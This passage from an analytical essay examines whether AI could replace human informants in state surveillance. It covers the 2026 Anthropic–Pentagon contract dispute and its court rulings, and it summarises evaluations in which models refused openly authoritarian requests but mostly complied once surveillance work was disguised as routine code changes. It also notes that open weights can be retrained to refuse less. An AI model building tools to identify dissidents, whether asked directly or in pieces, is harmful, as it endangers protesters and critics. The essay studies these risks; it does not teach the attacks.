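The longest public fight over such dependence, between Anthropic and the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), began in February 2026. Anthropic had put its models on the government's classified networks, where officials used them for intelligence analysis and planning. The Department wanted contracts that permitted "any lawful use". In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance within the United States and fully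 autonomous weapons. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work and promised to help the Department move to another supplier if the Department dropped Anthropic.

The next day, the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Department cancelled the company's contracts, began removing Claude and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic sued in two courts. It pointed out that the Department was also requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

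Gellis and Masnick report on Techdirt that in August a federal court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and issued a permanent injunction. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different statute, upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the litigation was continuing in November.

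The dispute shows that a supplier could refuse, and that the government took the refusal seriously enough to punish it. It was about what a contract would allow, and is not evidence that the Department had planned to monitor Americans en masse. The demand for six more months of service suggests that the Department could not replace Claude immediately. But it had other suppliers, and Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demands. One company's refusal therefore mainly delays a government, unless its competitors refuse too.

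A model might also refuse by itself. For *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andy Hall gave five leading models 138 authoritarian tasks in March 2026, such as designing a system to identify protest organisers by their faces. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, and Gemini resisted most of them. Grok complied with half, and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. Hall then asked for a routine code change, leaving the purpose to be inferred from the surrounding code. Nearly every model complied nearly every time, even when the code made the purpose obvious. In one of the rare refusals, Claude would not improve a program for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their activities.

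In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 surveillance tasks when asked plainly, a less reassuring result than Hall got from direct requests. Hall's direct requests were openly authoritarian, though, while some of Hussain's tasks could have been ordinary technical work, such as a facial recognition system with several cameras. Both tests suggest that a government could get considerable help by dividing the work into dull pieces. Hall used other AI models to score the answers, and his exact percentages are already out of date because companies have replaced the versions he tested.

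A government can avoid much of this dependence by running its own copy of a model. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone with suitable computers can use one without the company's permission and retrain it to refuse less. Reading Charleston's transcripts would not have required the strongest model available. Suppliers and model safeguards therefore protect the public more from uses that need the best systems than from the routine reading of transcribed speech.

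The operators are harder to do without, although there may be very few of them. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons, that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", also applies to surveillance. Wilson, LaRoche and Prioleau each had to decide whether to talk, and Patrick apparently decided not to. If three technicians ran the microphones, far fewer people could choose to keep quiet.

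### What would decide between these views

To tell whether AI is replacing informants, researchers could record how the government first learned of each plot it discovered. If AI is replacing them, more of the first leads should come from intercepted speech and data, and fewer from people. Surprise attacks and risings should also not increase when the government dismisses its informants. Counting informants before and after a government installs AI would help, but it is a weaker measure because a ruler might keep informants out of habit or to give supporters jobs.

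That would still leave out the plots nobody found. An agency could avoid this problem by staging plots of its own. It could have trusted officers recruit one another for a harmless secret task, some by phone and others only face to face among old friends, without telling the analysts or the informants. Because it would know how many plots it had staged, it could calculate what share the machines found, what share people reported and how many innocent groups it investigated by mistake. Amodei would be largely right if the machines found most of the face-to-face plots among friends, but if only people reported them, rulers would still need informants like LaRoche.

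Testing whether the government depends on the people who build its AI would require seeing what happens after a supplier withdraws or a model refuses. If the Pentagon replaces Claude within a few months and can still do everything it did before, no single company has much of a veto. If the work stops or gets noticeably worse, the government depends on a few engineers instead of many informants.
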